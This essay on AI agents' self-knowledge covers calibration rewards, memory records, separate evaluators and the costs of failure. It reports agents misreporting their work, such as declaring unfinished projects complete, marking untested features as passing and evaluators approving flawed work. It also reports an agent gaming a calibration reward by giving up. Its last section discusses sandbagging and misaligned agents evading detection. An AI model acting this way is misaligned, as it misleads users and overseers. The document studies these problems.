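| Experiment | Calibration error, without → with | Success, without → with |
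|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, questions with missing paragraphs | 0.37 → 0.03 | 63.0% → 62.1% |
| Xuan and colleagues, smallest search agent, original reward | 0.53 → 0.09 | 43.1% → 22.3% |
| Xuan and colleagues, same agent, corrected reward | 0.53 → 0.30 | 43.1% → 45.5% |
| Hathidara, household text game | 0.43 → 0.05–0.12 | 18.8% → 18.9–20.3% |

Measures of self-knowledge can be misleading on their own, as the second row shows. That agent also had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. It would look like the study's best judge of its own limits, but it answered only about half as many questions correctly as before. If an agent gives up on a question and reports no confidence in its answer, its forecast will be accurate because giving up made the answer wrong.

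Hathidara's experiment is the closest of the three to long-running work, since the agent had to take many steps and state at each one how likely it was to finish the task. During training, the agent attempted each task six times. Hathidara scored every confidence estimate against the attempt's final result, so the agent couldn't earn the reward by judging only whether its latest step looked right.

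Most of the improvement in calibration came from the agent becoming less confident overall. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the version of the reward. This was much closer to the 6% of its steps that belonged to successful attempts. (Failed attempts took more steps, so this figure is lower than the share of attempts that succeeded.) Training also helped the agent recognise hopeless tasks from the first step, before it had seen the result of any action.

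But this didn't make the agent much better at choosing its work. If it had attempted only the half of the tasks it was most confident about in the first few steps, it would have succeeded about 36% of the time before training and 35% to 36% after. Its success rate across all tasks also stayed flat. In a second text game, success rose from 14.6% for an untrained agent to 26.2% for the trained one. But the training rewarded success as well as calibration, so the increase may have come entirely from ordinary practice.

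Rewards for calibration therefore reliably make agents more realistic about their limits and, with a suitable formula, do so with little loss of accuracy. There is little evidence so far that they help agents get more done. All these agents were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. Their tasks were also fixed, so they couldn't use what they knew about their limits to choose a better plan.

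### Records that outlast the agent's memory

When agents on long tasks run out of context space, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that this means deciding irreversibly what to keep without knowing which details later steps will need. An agent could forget that a survey still needs a sorting step, as may have happened in the Village's human-subjects study. If its summary says the survey is finished, the agent could then misjudge its progress.

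The test is to keep the facts somewhere else. According to a summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a November 2025 engineering post by Anthropic, the company's engineers wanted to solve three problems. Agents tried to build a whole program at once and ran out of space halfway. In later sessions, agents saw that some of the work existed and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them properly.

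In Anthropic's harness, one agent first turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a set of files. According to AI Engineer, these include a progress file, a script for starting the program, and a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its tests. A Git repository keeps every earlier version of the code. An agent starting a new session can read these files and see that, say, 12 of 30 features work, without having to remember what happened or guess from how the code looks.

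This ought to raise completion, because it gives the agent information it needs to continue. It could also make the agent's reports more accurate, since an agent that can see 18 failing features may be less likely to say it has finished. But records can be wrong. If the agent sets the flags itself, a false "pass" will mislead every later session. In the Village, the agents' written notes kept them believing in a non-existent contact list for days.

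A record of what happened is safer than a record of what the agent concluded, so Anthropic's later system keeps a complete log of events outside the model's context, and the agent can reread any part of it. An agent unsure whether a contact list had ever existed could look in the log for when somebody created it, though it would still have to think of looking. Anthropic reports that the new system responds much faster, but gives no figures for how often agents complete their work or judge their progress correctly.

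A controlled test would give the same long task to agents with compaction only, with their own notes, and with a full log. At several points, researchers would ask each agent what it had finished and check the answer against the files. If the log made the answers more accurate but didn't raise the completion rate, forgetting would explain the misjudgements but not the failures to finish.

Anthropic's engineers also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it seemed to believe was its context limit, a habit they call "context anxiety". Better records wouldn't solve this problem, and compaction wasn't enough to stop it. They had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with a written handover.

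This is some evidence that agents stop early because of what they believe about their remaining space, though the engineers don't report a trial in which only that belief changed. A reset also removes old mistakes and irrelevant text, either of which could have affected the agent's work. When the engineers used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the agent no longer stopped early, and the resets were no longer useful.

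### A separate evaluator

Agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. An engineer at Anthropic reported seeing this during several months of work on website design and long programming jobs. The problem was worst in design, where no automatic test can show that a layout is dull.

The remedy was to have one agent do the work and another judge it. In the first version, a planning agent turned a short request into a detailed specification. A builder then wrote the program one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running program in a browser as a user would. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agreed on what would count as finished, which came to 27 criteria for one part of a game editor. If the program fell short, the evaluator sent back a list of faults.

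The engineer asked both a single agent and the full team to build a program for making simple video games. The single agent produced an editor that looked reasonable, but characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The team produced a game the engineer could play, although a wall blocked part of the level.

This is a gain in completion, because the evaluator's criticism led to repairs. However, the comparison uses only one run of each kind, and the team cost more than 20 times as much. The team also had a planner and a fixed definition of "finished", so the evaluator may account for only part of the gain. To isolate its effect, researchers could let a single agent spend the same amount checking its own work in the same browser against the same criteria.

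The evaluator was also too lenient in early runs. It found real problems, concluded that they didn't matter and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgements seemed reasonable. Kaddour and colleagues likewise found that separate reviewers greatly overrated finished code, including code by other models. Agents may therefore be as lenient towards any plausible work as they are towards their own.

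The engineer argues that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work. This may be true of prompts but seems less true of training. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a separate model trained to predict whether answers were right had a calibration error of 0.07. The model trained to judge its own answers did slightly better, at 0.03, and was also slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, without needing a second model. But the experiment used short answers, which are far simpler to judge than whether a program works.

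An evaluator's criticism helps an agent complete its task only if the agent can act on it. The game builder could connect a control to a character once it knew that the connection was missing, but an uninteresting experiment is much harder to fix. The research agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues had a separate reviewer, whose criticism made their papers more honest but no more interesting. When an agent can't repair its work, an evaluator can still help choose among several attempts, as Rahman and colleagues' small model Scout did.

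The Anthropic engineer later repeated the work with Claude Opus 4.6 and removed parts of the harness to see which still mattered. The model no longer needed to work one feature at a time. The evaluator added cost without much benefit on jobs the model could do reliably by itself, but it still found serious gaps on harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

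An agent that misjudges its limits may plan too little instead of too much, and the planner corrected this error. Without the planner, the builder started on the short request at once and produced a program with fewer features. The engineer had told the planner to be ambitious, and the team then built more than the single agent had attempted. An instruction to be more modest could therefore have made this project worse.

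### Lack of ability

If agents fail mostly because they aren't good enough at the tasks, all these interventions may address a minor problem. Newer agents complete far more tasks than older ones, but Barkan and colleagues found that, outside the Claude family, newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they would solve. An earlier study, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), calculated how much 15 models would earn from contracts if they acted on their own forecasts. The least capable, Llama 3 70B, would have earned the most because it was less overconfident than the others. If models can come to complete far more tasks without getting better at predicting which ones they will solve, poor self-prediction can't have been the main thing holding them back.

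Anthropic's experience with its harnesses seems to support this. Its engineers added resets and feature-by-feature work to make up for one model's weaknesses, and the next models did well without them. A developer who waits for a better model may solve the problem with less effort than one who teaches the current model about its limits.

The objection is largely right for fixed tasks. Better self-knowledge would not have turned any of GPT-5.2-Codex's 65 failures into a success. It could only have saved money or led the agent to ask for help. Hathidara's results fit this, since the agent's forecasts became much more realistic but its success rate in the household game stayed the same.

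The objection is weaker for open-ended goals, because an agent that can choose its plan can choose one within its ability. When the organisers told the Village's agents to drop the payments, the agents went from planning an impossible study to running a flawed survey, though they had become no more capable. An agent that knew its limits from the start would have had four more days for the work.

Improvements in ability are also hard to separate from improvements in self-knowledge. When Claude Opus 4.5 stopped wrapping up early, it may have become better at long tasks partly because it no longer misjudged how much room it had. The evidence on self-prediction is also mixed. In *Blind Spots*, the strongest of three models was the least overconfident, even when its success rate was close to another model's.

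### When failure is cheap

An agent's optimism may also be sensible. Suppose a success is worth r dollars and a failure costs c dollars. In their earlier study, Barkan and colleagues give the rule for accepting a task as

p > c / (r + c),

where p is the chance of success. If a coding agent can earn a dollar for a fix and a failed attempt costs five cents of computing, it should try whenever its chance is above 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5%. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time and thinks it will succeed 90% of the time makes the same choice as one that knows the truth. Many tests of agents have these terms, since a failed attempt costs the agent nothing at all. The threshold is then zero, just as it is for a student who loses no marks for guessing.

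The argument is sound for a first attempt at a task with an automatic check, and for a few more attempts after that. An agent with an independent 35% chance of success on each attempt has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

However, attempts at the same task usually aren't independent. On one task in *Blind Spots*, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 times. At five cents an attempt, it would have spent $1.60 trying to earn a dollar. An optimistic agent needs a way to notice that it is making no progress, and many of the agents on long tasks lacked one.

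Failure is also cheap only if somebody notices it. If the agent reports a broken fix as finished and the user later spends three dollars' worth of time finding the fault, the cost of failure rises to $3.05. The agent should then accept only tasks it has at least a 75% chance of completing. An optimistic agent that expects to succeed 90% of the time still accepts, but a well-calibrated agent with a 35% chance declines. A developer could therefore tolerate optimistic plans but be strict about optimistic reports. An agent that says "this will probably fail, but it is worth five cents to find out" keeps the benefits of optimism without misleading anyone.

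Failures on long tasks are less likely to be minor or easy to undo. A failed attempt may waste a week or send strangers emails containing false claims, which the agent can't take back before trying again.

### Risks of better self-prediction

Better self-prediction would also help agents that do harm. Barkan and colleagues raised this concern in their earlier study and modelled several situations in which a failed attempt has bad consequences for the agent. An overconfident agent tends to attempt tasks it can't do, which wastes its resources and makes it easier to catch. An agent that accurately predicted which harmful actions would succeed could avoid the others. A model hiding its ability during a test would also find it easier to aim for a believable score if it could predict its own results.

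The researchers found that current models predicted their own performance poorly, but already well enough to affect the researchers' risk estimates. They saw no general improvement as models became more capable, except that newer Claude models seemed somewhat better at aiming for a chosen test score. The forecasts came from ordinary programming problems, so they are only a rough guide to how well a model could predict its success at harmful tasks.

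The risk of misuse depends mostly on how well a model distinguishes likely successes from likely failures. A person who misuses a model can correct a constant bias in its estimates by looking at its past results. In Barkan and colleagues' calculation, GPT-4.1 accepted every contract on its own estimates and made no profit. With a cutoff chosen from its real results, it accepted only contracts that it rated above 97% and earned about 10 cents per contract, while perfect foresight would have earned 50 cents. Training the model to be less overconfident would therefore give such a user little benefit. A misaligned agent acting alone might not have those results, so it would gain more from the training.

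The same self-knowledge lets a well-behaved agent decline work or ask for help, which users need on every long task. Developers could get part of this benefit at less risk from logs and evaluators they control, because they can use these to judge the agent's work without making the agent a better forecaster. But an evaluator that only checks finished work can't stop an agent from starting a task it shouldn't. To prevent that, the agent or whoever assigns the task needs a realistic forecast beforehand.
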